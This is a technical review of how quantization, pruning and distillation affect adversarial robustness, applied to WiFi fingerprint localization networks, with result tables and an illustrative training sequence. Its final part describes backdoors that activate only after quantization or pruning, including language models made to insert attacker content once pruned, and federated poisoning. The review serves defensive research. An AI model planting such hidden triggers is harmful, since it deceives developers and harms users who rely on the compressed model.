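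The table gives the ResNet's accuracy in percent. Without an attack, it was 88.3 at 32 bits and 87.5 at 8 bits. The Square attack tries changing random square patches of the input and keeps the harmful changes.

| Attack | 32-bit network | 8-bit copy, attacked directly | 8-bit copy, attack designed on the 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, limited per pixel | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
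| DeepFool | 6.6 | not possible | 78.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, limited per pixel | 0.0 | not possible | 5.6 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | not possible | 9.8 |

The last column shows that 8-bit quantization is not an excellent defence, although a developer who used only direct attacks would conclude that it is. Costa and Pinto also estimated the slopes and found that 70 percent were zero at 32 bits and 88 percent at 8 bits.

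They nevertheless conclude that quantization makes networks somewhat more robust, by moving images farther from the point where the answer changes. Their evidence includes results from the Boundary attack, which starts with a large change to an image and gradually reduces it. The attack needed a total change of 1.38 to make the 8-bit ResNet misclassify images, but only 0.19 for the 32-bit one. However, AutoAttack brought the same 8-bit network below 10 percent accuracy with an average total change of 0.17. Much smaller changes could therefore cause errors in the 8-bit network, but the Boundary attack had failed to find them.

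DeepFool's attacks transferred poorly because it stops as soon as the 32-bit network's answer changes, so a slight difference in the 8-bit copy is often enough to restore the right answer. AutoAttack changed the images about twice as much, and its attacks transferred almost completely. To make an attack transfer, an attacker only has to change the image a little more than is needed to fool the 32-bit network.

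Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM, BIM and SPSA attacks transferred poorly between precisions. But they trained the networks separately, so the networks differed in more than rounding. A copy converted after training is much closer to its original. Bernhard's group and Costa and Pinto both attribute poor transfer to gradients that point in different directions. Costa and Pinto measured a similarity of zero between the 32-bit and 16-bit gradients for two of their three networks. A measurement fault seems more likely than a true zero, because 16-bit rounding is extremely fine and PGD attacks on the ResNet transferred to its 16-bit copy without any loss.

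In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker did not have the network's weights. They sent 50,000 images to a neural network for microcontrollers, trained a substitute network on its outputs, and used the substitute to design attacks on the original. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3 to 38.0 percent and the 32-bit version's from 84.8 to 40.2 percent. For a network that detects people, accuracy fell from 86.1 to 75.7 percent at 8 bits and from 86.5 to 74.4 percent at 32 bits. With 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two between the versions could be due to chance.

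The group says its attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, it did more damage than ZOO and Square, which use the network's confidence scores, but at 32 bits ZOO and one version of Square did more. The group's attack did nearly the same damage at both precisions, while ZOO and Square did less at 8 bits, as one would expect if quantization hides gradients. The Boundary attack, which uses only the network's final answers, did more damage than the group's attack even at 8 bits, but it needs thousands of queries per image. The comparison also uses different attack sizes, with a limit of 0.03 per pixel for the group's attack and 0.01 for one version of Square.

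Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that the queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip. To attack a wristband that reports which room it is in, the attacker would have to get inside the device and feed it thousands of fingerprints. A phone app is easier to attack because it already contains the network.

Evil twins change a few readings by a large amount, much like an image attack that places a conspicuous patch on part of a picture. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a patch designed on one full-precision ResNet succeeded in 84 percent of cases on a larger one, and patches lost little of their effect on networks quantized to as few as 2 bits. Large changes survive rounding, so quantization is unlikely to protect a localization network from a few strong transmitters.

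Costa and Pinto then added adversarial training and quantized the trained networks. PGD training lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy to 82.2 percent, and conversion to 8 bits lowered it by only another 0.4 points. Every training-based defence that worked at 32 bits also worked at 16 and 8. This is encouraging for small devices, but they count a defence as working if accuracy under attack stays within 20 points of the original clean accuracy, so a defence could lose several points to quantization and still count as working.

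### Pruning

Suppose a unit distinguishes the hall from the kitchen by adding up 200 weighted readings, one per access point, each measured from the midpoint between the two rooms. A positive total means "hall". Ten of the readings have a weight of 1 and the other 190 have a weight of 0.1. In the hall every reading is 0.1 (10 dB) above the midpoint, so the total is 10 × 0.1 + 190 × 0.01 = 2.9. Pruning the 190 small weights lowers the total to 1.0, so without an attack the unit still answers "hall" correctly.

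Whether the pruned unit is easier to attack depends on the attacker:

| Attack | Total before pruning | Total after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| All 200 readings lowered by 9 dB | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Five important readings lowered by 50 dB | 0.4 | -1.5 |

The full and pruned units both fail when malware changes every reading by 10 dB. Five evil twins fool only the pruned unit. The small weights that pruning removed had spread the decision over so many access points that five could not change the result.

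Pruning can also help. If the 190 small weights only reflect chance patterns in the training data, they add nothing to the total on average, but an attacker can still use them. The unpruned total is then 1.0, and changing every reading by 3.4 dB is enough to reverse the answer, compared with 10 dB after pruning. According to *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019), earlier experiments found that moderate pruning made networks more resistant, but that keeping fewer than 5 percent of the parameters could make them more fragile.

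Adversarially trained networks probably have fewer weights that can be removed without harm. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* that VGG-16 had fewer weights near zero after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Pruning the same share of weights would then remove more of the ones the network uses.

Engineers often train a network, prune it and retrain it to recover lost accuracy. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) follows this order, removing between 20 and 80 percent of the weights after PGD training. The retraining itself can reduce robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applied structured pruning, which removes whole parts of each layer, to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and then fine-tuned it. The network's robustness fell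 much faster than its clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning images included attacks. An operator who retrains a localization network on clean fingerprints after a router disappears might cause a similar loss without any pruning.

Ye and colleagues instead pruned during PGD training, so that the network could adapt to losing filters while it learned to resist attacks. They compared the pruned networks with small networks trained against PGD from the start. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD, in percent. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs.

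| Final network | Small from the start | Pruned from a network eight times as wide | The wide network, unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, about 13,000 parameters | 11.4 / 11.4 | 97.3 / 92.2 | 98.9 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 at a sixteenth of its width | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.5 / 38.0 | 77.3 / 47.3 |

The small digit network has the same layer sizes as the smallest network that Mądry and colleagues tried, which gave the same answer for every image after PGD training. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing the starting weights, ten times each, and training from scratch almost always failed. But the pruned version shows that a network of this size can resist the attack if training finds the right weights. This removes one of the main reasons for doubting that a small localization network can be robust. At 8 bits, 13,000 parameters take up about 13 KiB.

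Size still mattered on CIFAR-10, which is a harder task. The pruned ResNet beat the one trained at the small size from the start, but its accuracy was 13 points lower than the wide network's on clean inputs and 9 points lower under attack. A large site with many similar fingerprints may behave more like CIFAR-10 than like digit recognition.

Removing single weights preserved accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs better than removing whole filters did. But ordinary processors run faster only when whole filters are removed, so a designer may have to choose between speed and robustness.

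### Distillation

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher only on the training fingerprints. In the two-access-point example from the previous section, a teacher that uses the two-threshold rule "hall if the first reading is between -69 and -49 dBm" withstands changes of 8 dB. A single-unit student with the rule "hall if the first reading is more than 2 dB above the second" agrees with the teacher on all three training fingerprints, but an attacker can mislead it by moving each reading slightly more than 1 dB.

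Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities doesn't solve this, because the student still sees them only at the same three fingerprints. The Bristol students were trained only on the room the teacher predicted, so they would have been unlikely to become robust even if their teachers had been.

There is also a technique called defensive distillation, which is meant to increase robustness, not to save space. The teacher's scores z become probabilities through

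Pᵢ = exp( zᵢ / T ) / ( the same expression summed over all classes )

where T is the temperature. For scores of 6, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 98, 2 and 0 percent at T = 1, and 45, 30 and 25 percent at T = 10. A student that learns from these softer targets should react less sharply to changes in its input.

Part of the apparent benefit may be gradient masking. If the student trains at temperature T = 10 and the device then runs it at T = 1, the inputs to its softmax are ten times larger than in training. Its probabilities are then almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradients an attacker needs almost vanish.

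In Costa and Pinto's tests, defensive distillation reduced the ResNet's clean accuracy from 88.3 to 82.9 percent. It increased the average change DeepFool needed to cause a misclassification only from 0.08 to 0.09, and did not increase it for the other two networks. PGD training increased it for all three. Defensive distillation protected the full-precision networks against one version of the Square attack, but against the other version it helped only the 8-bit copies, where hidden gradients already hamper direct attacks.

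Defensive distillation leaves the network the same size, so we can learn little from these results about the effect of shrinking one. None of these groups measured how ordinary distillation into a smaller student affects robustness, so the case against relying on it rests on the argument above.

### Why the results conflict

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) notes that experiments have produced contradictory results. Many of them test different things. Without adversarial training, a network has almost no accuracy left under a strong attack, so compression can't lower it much further. A weak attack leaves more accuracy to lose, but it can also fail against the compressed network and make compression look like a defence. Light and heavy compression can also have opposite effects, and retraining can restore robustness or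 reduce it further.

The table therefore lists the starting network and the attack next to each result. Arrows run from the uncompressed network to the compressed one, except for defensive distillation, where they run from the ordinary network to the distilled one.

| Method and degree | Source | Adversarially trained? | Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
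| 8-bit, converted after training | Costa and Pinto | no | AutoAttack, transferred | 88.3 → 87.5 | 7.1 → 9.8 |
| 8-bit, on a microcontroller | Huckelberry and colleagues | no | PGD, from a substitute | 84.8 → 85.3 | 40.2 → 38.0 |
| 8-bit, converted after training | Costa and Pinto | yes | several | 82.2 → 81.8 | defences that work at 32 bits still work |
| 5-bit activations | Lin and colleagues | no | FGSM | 94.8 → 94.7 | 39.3 → 30.2 |
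| 4-bit weights only | Bernhard and colleagues | no | BIM | 89 → 88 | 7 → 8 |
| 2-bit activations, during training | Lin and colleagues | yes | PGD | 83.5 → 79.0 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | Bernhard and colleagues | no | Carlini-Wagner | 89 → 79 | 3 → 11 |
| Filters pruned to an eighth of the width, during training | Ye and colleagues | yes | PGD | 77.3 → 64.5 | 47.3 → 38.0 |
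| Structured pruning after training, then fine-tuning | *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* | yes | not compared here | falls | falls much faster |
| Defensive distillation, same size | Costa and Pinto | no | DeepFool | 88.3 → 82.9 | change needed: 0.08 → 0.09 |

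## Compressing a network without losing its robustness

Ordinary pruning and distillation use only unaltered inputs to decide which weights to remove or what the student should copy, so a network can lose much of its resistance to attack unnoticed. Researchers have therefore added attacked inputs to pruning, distillation and quantization. Each of these methods takes more work than adversarially training a small network from the start, so each should be compared with that small network. Unless noted otherwise, the experiments below use CIFAR-10 photographs and attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. Table cells give clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, in percent.

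### Pruning by the effect on attacked inputs

Pruning usually removes the smallest weights, although in the example of the hall and the kitchen these kept five evil twins from changing the answer. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, instead choose the weights that keep the adversarial loss lowest:

minimize over m the average of [ max L( f(x + δ; θ ⊙ m), y ) over every δ that stays within ε ], with at most k ones in m

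Here θ holds the weights of a network that has already had adversarial training, and m is a mask that multiplies each weight by 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). There are far too many masks to try them all, so HYDRA gives each weight a score and adjusts the scores by gradient:

1. Each score starts in proportion to its weight, divided by the largest weight in the layer.
2. The k weights with the largest scores stay on, and the rest are switched off.
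3. PGD attacks this pruned network, and the loss on the attacked inputs gives a gradient for every score, including those of weights that are off. The weights themselves don't change.
4. After 20 rounds of this, the lowest-scoring weights go for good, and the remaining ones get further adversarial training.

Suppose four weights have scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10, and pruning keeps the two with the highest scores. If the gradient indicates that keeping the third weight would reduce the loss under attack, its score might rise to 0.41, and it would replace the second weight.

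The table compares HYDRA with the alternatives on VGG-16, using a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. The unpruned network scored 82.7 / 51.9.

| Weights removed | Small network trained from the start | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7 / 45.6 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
| 95% | 71.5 / 42.3 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
| 99% | 34.4 / 24.6 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

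Under attack, HYDRA outperforms the small network by 4 points when 90 percent of the weights are removed and by 17 points when 99 percent are. To fit SENTINEL in 64 KB at 8 bits per weight, one would have to remove about 97 percent of its weights, which is in the range where HYDRA helps most. A localization network that starts out small needs less pruning, so it has less to gain from HYDRA.

Removing the right weights can even create robustness. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 that had no adversarial training and removed half of its weights, using the adversarial loss to choose which ones. Accuracy under attack rose from zero to 43.5 percent, even though they did not change the remaining weights.

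HYDRA's networks also tolerated 8-bit quantization, which lowered either accuracy by less than half a point. But pruning saves less storage than the percentages suggest, because the positions of the surviving weights must be stored too. VGG-16 for these small photographs has about 15 million weights, so 99 percent pruning leaves 150,000, or 146 KiB at 8 bits. Marking their positions with one bit per original weight would take another 1.8 MB. Recording the gaps between surviving weights instead would take about as much space as the weights themselves.

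Removing whole filters hurts robustness much more than removing individual weights. With half of VGG-16's filters removed, accuracy under attack was 38.0 percent with HYDRA and 34.7 percent with ordinary filter pruning. Both are lower than HYDRA's accuracy under attack with 99 percent of individual weights removed.

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, while its successor HARP also learns how much to remove from each one (*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, 2025). Both use scores to choose which weights to keep, so when two scores are as close as 0.40 and 0.38, a tiny shift changes which weight stays. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by first shifting the scores slightly at each step in the direction that most increases the loss, then updating them from there. This favours masks (selections of weights to keep)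 that still work after small shifts, but it requires an extra gradient calculation per step.

The following results are for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, a harder test than PGD alone:

| Weights removed | HYDRA | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.7 / 47.6 | 81.3 / 48.9 | 81.4 / 50.1 |
| 90% | 80.9 / 46.8 | 81.6 / 49.5 | 82.1 / 50.3 |
| 95% | 80.8 / 43.0 | 82.9 / 48.3 | 82.7 / 49.5 |
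| 99% | 80.5 / 36.1 | 80.7 / 42.2 | 81.5 / 43.0 |

From the top to the bottom of the HYDRA column, clean accuracy barely changes, while accuracy under attack falls by 11 points. HARP prevents about half of that loss. S2AP adds roughly a point of accuracy under attack, but the gain is less consistent than Piras and colleagues claim. On the SVHN house-number dataset, S2AP lowered accuracy under attack in four of 24 comparisons, once by 5 points.

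*Two is Better than One* (2025), which proposes a rival defence based on ensembles, argues that robust pruning methods lose general robustness at high sparsity and struggle against attacks adapted to them. The table supports the first objection. On the second, Sehwag and colleagues tried gradient-free attacks and attacks of up to 1,000 steps, and found no sign that pruning had merely hidden the gradients.

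### Distillation on attacked inputs

The previous section argued against ordinary distillation, and *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested it experimentally. The student was MobileNetV2, an image network designed for phones. When the teacher had no adversarial training, the student's accuracy under PGD attack was zero. When the teacher was a robust ResNet-18 with 44.5 percent accuracy under PGD, the student reached 38.2 percent without training on any attacked images. But with a robust Wide ResNet as the teacher, at 45.8 percent, the student reached only 5.5 percent, so a developer can't count on ordinary distillation to preserve robustness.

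The result also depended on training the small network only on the teacher's answers. When the true labels made up a tenth of the training objective, the figure fell from 38.2 percent to 8.0 percent. The Bristol group had found that same mixture best for accuracy on its wearables.

Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) asks the student to give the teacher's answer even when its input is under attack:

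loss = α · t² · KL( S(x + δ), T(x) ) + (1 − α) · L( S(x), y )

S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, t is the temperature, and KL measures the disagreement between two lists of probabilities, usually as Σ P_T · log( P_T / P_S ). For each training input, PGD searches for the change δ that most increases the student's error. The formula then compares the student's answer on the altered input with the teacher's answer on the original, and the gradient is used to adjust the student's weights. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set α to 1, which drops the second term.

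They tested ARD with PGD. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used AutoAttack and a far stronger teacher, the network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71 percent accuracy under attack. The table shows the MobileNetV2 students from both papers. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an input.

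| Source and attack | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues, PGD | adversarial training, no teacher | 80.5 / 46.9 |
| | TRADES, no teacher | 83.6 / 44.8 |
| | ARD, teacher without adversarial training | 84.2 / 44.6 |
| | ARD, robust teacher | 82.6 / 50.4 |
| Lee and Chung, AutoAttack | adversarial training, no teacher | 83.5 / 41.5 |
| | TRADES, no teacher | 81.8 / 46.5 |
| | ARD, very robust teacher | 83.7 / 41.2 |
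| | SAAD, very robust teacher | 82.0 / 49.9 |

In the 2019 experiments, a robust teacher raised the student's accuracy under attack by 3.5 points over adversarial training alone. Even with a teacher that had no robustness, the student reached 44.6 percent, so most of the protection came from training on attacked inputs. In the newer experiments, ARD with the stronger teacher produced a student that did no better than one given plain adversarial training and 5 points worse than one trained with TRADES.

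Lee and Chung attribute this to the teacher's overconfidence. The strong teacher still gives one class nearly all the probability on inputs that the student misclassifies, and training the student to match those probabilities makes it memorize its training images. Their method, SAAD, weights each attacked input by the entropy of the teacher's output, −Σ P_T · log P_T. Class probabilities of 99 and 1 percent have an entropy of 0.06, while 60, 30 and 10 percent have an entropy of 0.90, so the second input gets 16 times the weight.

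SAAD beat TRADES by 3.4 points, but choosing a different teacher can improve robustness more. With an older distillation method, a ResNet-18 student reached 52.2 percent robust accuracy when its teacher had only 56.9 percent, but 44.1 percent when its teacher had 73.71 percent. Using SAAD with the stronger teacher raised the student's robust accuracy to about 50 percent.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a student memorizes noise when its teacher is confident on examples the student can't learn robustly. Lee and Chung suggest judging a teacher by its uncertainty on those examples. In localization, the counterpart is neighbouring reference points whose fingerprints an attacker can make identical. If the teacher is 99 percent sure of one of them, the student can't match that confidence robustly.

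### Quantization with attacks in the training

Adversarial quantization-aware training puts the rounding inside the adversarial objective:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L( f_Q(x + δ; θ), y ) over every δ that stays within ε ]

where f_Q is the network with rounded weights and activations. At each step the computer rounds the current weights, runs PGD against the rounded network, and calculates the loss on the attacked input. The straight-through estimator carries the gradient past the rounding, both for the attack and for the update. The update goes to a full-precision copy of the weights, which the next step rounds again.

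Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, compared this with simpler methods on a ResNet-20 under PGD attack. The standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, which makes it one of the smaller networks in this literature.

| Starting weights and training | 4 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, converted without retraining | 76.2 / 47.8 | 77.0 / 46.6 | 77.1 / 46.4 |
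| Robust, retrained on clean images | 89.0 / 0.1 | 90.5 / 0.0 | 90.9 / 0.0 |
| Robust, retrained on attacked images | 76.2 / 48.5 | 77.4 / 47.4 | 77.5 / 46.3 |
| Random, trained on attacked images | 72.2 / 45.8 | 74.4 / 46.8 | 76.3 / 46.8 |

Retraining on clean images is the only serious mistake here. It removed the network's robustness but raised accuracy on clean images by about 13 points, so a developer who didn't test the network against attacks would think the retraining had succeeded.

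The other routes differ little. At 8 bits, adversarial retraining scored less than a point higher under attack than simple conversion, too little to justify the extra training unless a test on the network in question shows a larger loss. At 2 bits, none of the networks with robust starting weights or adversarial training converged. Li and colleagues write that robustness falls with precision after simple conversion, but their figures show it rising slightly as precision drops from 32 to 4 bits. The rise could be due to chance, or to gradient masking, since the figures come from PGD alone.

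The training method in *Defensive Quantization* limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. According to *ODG-Q* (2022), this method adds little computation but protects less well than training on attacked inputs.

Developers can also compress a network before fine-tuning it on adversarial inputs. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that pruned and quantized networks became about as robust this way as adversarially trained ones. The ResNet-18 in the previous section, which lost whole parts of its layers, did not recover so well. Compressing first may therefore work when the compression is light but fail with heavy structured pruning.

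### A combined method for IoT devices

In *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense* (FRUCT conference, 2025), Yadulla, Konda and colleagues propose a method for IoT devices that prunes a robust network using the neural tangent kernel as a guide, distils robustness into the pruned network with an attention-based method, and uses friendly adversarial training. The kernel describes how a training step on one input changes a network's output for another. Friendly adversarial training stops each attack early so the network doesn't have to learn from needlessly extreme changes to its inputs.

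The printed method is simpler than these names suggest. To decide how much to prune, it attaches an extra output to each layer i and calculates

dᵢ = KL( Qᵢ(x), Q(x) )

where Qᵢ is the layer's own answer and Q the final one. Layers with a small dᵢ lose more filters. This formula contains no tangent kernel. The later layers would normally be closest to the final answer, so they would lose the most.

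The distillation formula compares only the outputs of the student and teacher, with no attention term. It also adds a filter that discards every training example the teacher gets wrong. With five fingerprints per reference point, this filter could remove all the examples from one location, probably one that is hard to recognize.

Yadulla and colleagues report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than three other pruning methods at equal computation, and better results than ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 trained from scratch. They show these results only as curves, for an attack of size 4/255. The abstract names CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the test data, but the experiments use Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. They also use TRADES instead of friendly adversarial training, and none ran on an IoT device. HYDRA and ARD are better starting points for a developer until someone publishes numerical results and code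 for this combination of pruning and adversarial training.

### Guarantees for a compressed network

Testing a network against a set of attacks can only show that those attacks failed. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a calculation proves that no change to the input within ε can alter the answer.

One such calculation, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest values each unit can take. In the hall example, changes of up to 9 dB leave every reading between 0.01 and 0.19 above the midpoint. The unpruned unit's total can't fall below the 0.29 already calculated for that attack, so the answer must remain "hall". This limit is exact for one unit, but over several layers the calculated ranges become wider than any an attacker could cause, so the method fails to certify some safe inputs.

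Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA with training based on such bounds, for perturbations of up to 2/255, equivalent to 0.8 dB. Before pruning, a convolutional network had 58.0 percent clean accuracy and 45.5 percent certified accuracy. These figures were 59.1 and 47.0 percent after pruning removed 90 percent of the weights, and 47.7 and 39.4 percent after it removed 99 percent. Heavy pruning can therefore leave a guarantee largely intact. Clean accuracy is low because the network was trained for the guarantee, and 0.8 dB is well below the ordinary fluctuation of an RSS reading.

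Quantization can invalidate a robustness certificate. For example, if rounding the weights to 8 bits can shift a unit's total by up to 0.04, a proven margin of 0.02 might vanish. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) therefore calculate the interval bounds for the integer network itself, both during training and in the final proof. Their verification procedure always finishes with a correct answer.

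### An illustrative sequence for a fingerprinting network

The following steps illustrate how a developer might apply these methods to RSS fingerprints. The numbers are invented, and the steps have not been tested.

The building has 203 access points and 60 reference points, with five training fingerprints at each reference point. The target device is a microcontroller with 64 KB of RAM. A student with one hidden layer of 64 units has 16,956 parameters, or about 17 KiB at 8 bits. A teacher with two hidden layers of 512 units each has 397,884 parameters.

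To train a robust teacher, the developer attacks each fingerprint with PGD, which starts from a random point within 10 dB and takes ten steps of 2.5 dB, keeping the readings between -100 and 0 dBm. A second attack lets five readings with large gradients take any value, as if evil twins had replaced those routers. The developer then tests several teachers on phones left out of training and checks how confident each teacher is on attacked fingerprints. A slightly less accurate teacher may be the better choice if it spreads its probability over neighbouring points.

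**Distillation on attacked fingerprints.** Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) trains the student on attacked fingerprints to match the teacher's saved predictions for the clean versions. Suppose that, for a clean fingerprint, the teacher assigns probabilities of 10, 70 and 20 percent to points 19, 20 and 21. The student assigns 13, 65 and 22 percent to the same fingerprint, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.01. When the fingerprint is attacked, the student assigns 20, 30 and 50 percent, and its divergence from the teacher's clean prediction rises to 0.34. ARD trains the student to reduce this second divergence.

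The developer first quantizes the student network to 8 bits without retraining. For static quantization, the sample fingerprints should include attacked ones, because an attack can push activations beyond their usual range. If the error under attack rises noticeably, the developer then runs a few rounds of quantization-aware training with attacked fingerprints.

The developer should test robustness by attacking the final integer model. PGD should maximize the expected distance error Σ Pⱼ · dⱼ, where Pⱼ is the network's probability for reference point j and dⱼ is that point's distance from the true position. The developer calculates these attacks on a simulation of the rounded network and on the full-precision student, adds a random search that needs no gradient, and rounds the altered readings to whole dBm, as a phone would report them. The developer then runs all the altered readings through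 the compiled file on the device and takes the largest error in metres for each fingerprint as the result.

Huckelberry and colleagues criticize earlier tests of 8-bit networks for reusing standard attacks without considering hardware-specific weaknesses, which is a reason to adapt the attacks at this stage too. The closest image research to the five-twin attack is on patch attacks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes a defence against them for quantized networks.

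The same tests should include a control network of 16,956 parameters, trained adversarially from the start and then simply converted to 8 bits. If the distilled student isn't clearly better than this control, training the teacher wasn't worth the effort. This is quite possible in a small building, since most of ARD's benefit on images came from the attacked inputs rather than the teacher.

### Time, data and retesting

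Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours on one graphics card to train a student with ARD. Adversarial training of the student took just as long, while ordinary distillation took 5 hours. The distillation times exclude training the teacher. A faster version of ARD also took 5 hours, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 50.4 to 37.1 percent. HYDRA needs 220 rounds of training in total, compared with 100 for the robust network it starts from. Li and colleagues report that adversarial quantization-aware training adds seven times as much time as ordinary training takes.

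Training time matters less for fingerprint networks because they are so small. In the illustration, the teacher and student together need about 2 million passes at 300 rounds each, and the control needs half that. But an operator with hundreds of buildings would have to repeat the training for each building and after every new survey.

The data may be harder to get. HYDRA's scores improved little until the pruning step had about 5,000 images. Li and colleagues also tried a method that copies a robust teacher without calculating attacks, and at 8 bits it reached 77.9 / 45.7 with 500 images, or 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. The same percentage of the building's data is only three fingerprints. A company that bought a finished network, or trained it on users' phones without collecting their fingerprints, may have none of the original data.

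Every build also needs its own attack test, since a 4-bit version, a different accelerator or a new compiler can round numbers differently. *ProARD* (2025) aims to produce a range of robust students for different devices, which would reduce training, but each student would still need testing. A stored set of attacked fingerprints can catch obvious faults in a new build within seconds, but it can't replace a new search for attacks, because those found on the old build may miss the new one's weak points.

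## Attacks that exploit the efficiency measure itself

Making a network more efficient can create new weaknesses. A supplier can prepare a network that works normally until someone quantizes or prunes it. An attacker can also alter inputs to keep an early-exit network running, when it would normally save energy by stopping once its confidence is high enough. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on image networks. The localization experiments below measure only the savings from early exits, so any claim about how these attacks would affect a fingerprinting network is an inference.

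### Faults that appear after quantization

Quantization rounds some weights up and others down, and in an honestly trained network these errors mostly cancel. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 203 readings of 0.3 each, and 8-bit rounding puts its weights on steps 0.004 apart. Rounding typically shifts the total by about 0.005. If every error had the same sign, the shift could reach 0.12, about 25 times as much. Whoever trains the network can influence where its weights lie between the steps, and therefore how rounding changes its outputs.

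Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained image networks to classify correctly at full precision but fail in a chosen way when rounded. In one variant, the rounded network failed on every image, and in another it failed on a single class. In a third, a backdoor made it give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the image contained a small white square. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 photographs, in percent.

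| Chosen fault | Measure | Network | 32 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | Accuracy on all images | ResNet-18 | 93.2 | 10.0 |
| | | MobileNetV2 | 92.0 | 10.0 |
| One class | Accuracy on that class | ResNet-18 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| | | MobileNetV2 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Backdoor | Marked images given the attacker's answer | ResNet-18 | 11.3 | 99.2 |
| | | MobileNetV2 | 9.2 | 96.6 |

With ten classes, 10 percent accuracy is chance. Without the attack, the same two networks lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy at 8 bits. But the attack did not always work at 8 bits. In VGG-16, the backdoor succeeded about 30 percent of the time at both 32 and 8 bits, and reached 96 percent only at 4 bits.

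A developer would soon notice a network that fails on everything, but the other two faults are easier to miss. In a building with 60 reference points, a fault at one of them would lower average accuracy by less than 2 points, which a developer could mistake for the usual accuracy loss from compression. The backdoored ResNet-18 also lost only about 2 points on unmarked images at 8 bits. In a localization network, the trigger might be an unusual combination of readings that a few transmitters could produce.

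Adding random noise to the weights did not remove the backdoor from ResNet-18, but retraining the whole network on a small part of its training data did. Retraining only the last layer was not enough. When Hong and colleagues adapted a compromised network to a new task this way, quantization reduced its accuracy from about 74 percent at full precision to between 20 and 24 percent. Labriji and colleagues' masked-CSI system also relies on retraining only its final part.

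Retraining on clean fingerprints alone could also remove a robust network's resistance to attack, as it did in Li and colleagues' image experiments. A developer should therefore include attacked fingerprints in the retraining. Hong and colleagues tested only ordinary retraining as a remedy for the hidden fault, so the developer should then check that the fault is gone.

Participants in federated learning can also plant a backdoor that works mainly after the shared network is quantized. In a simulation with 100 participants, five dishonest ones raised the backdoor's success rate in the 4-bit version of the network from 20 to 81 percent, while the rate at full precision stayed below 20 percent. *SAFELOC* examines fingerprints and unquantized weights, so its protection against poisoned training data would need a separate test against this attack.

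### Later attacks and defences

Pruning can also activate a hidden fault. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared language models that behaved normally before pruning but inserted the attacker's chosen content in up to 99.5 percent of tests after it.

A backdoor can also come from the compression software. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack in which the quantization tool can put a backdoor into a clean network. According to the paper, earlier attacks depend on the victim's quantization method, and even minor changes to it can neutralize them. But changing the method isn't reliable protection. Hong and colleagues found that a network prepared for one scale per channel also misbehaved with one scale per layer. Two of the three error-reducing quantization methods they tried left the backdoor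 about 99 percent effective at 8 bits.

Some defences change the weights or the rounding on purpose. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose QVec, which first measures how far quantization moves each weight and then shifts the original weight the opposite way:

δ = Q(W) − W, then W′ = W − α · δ

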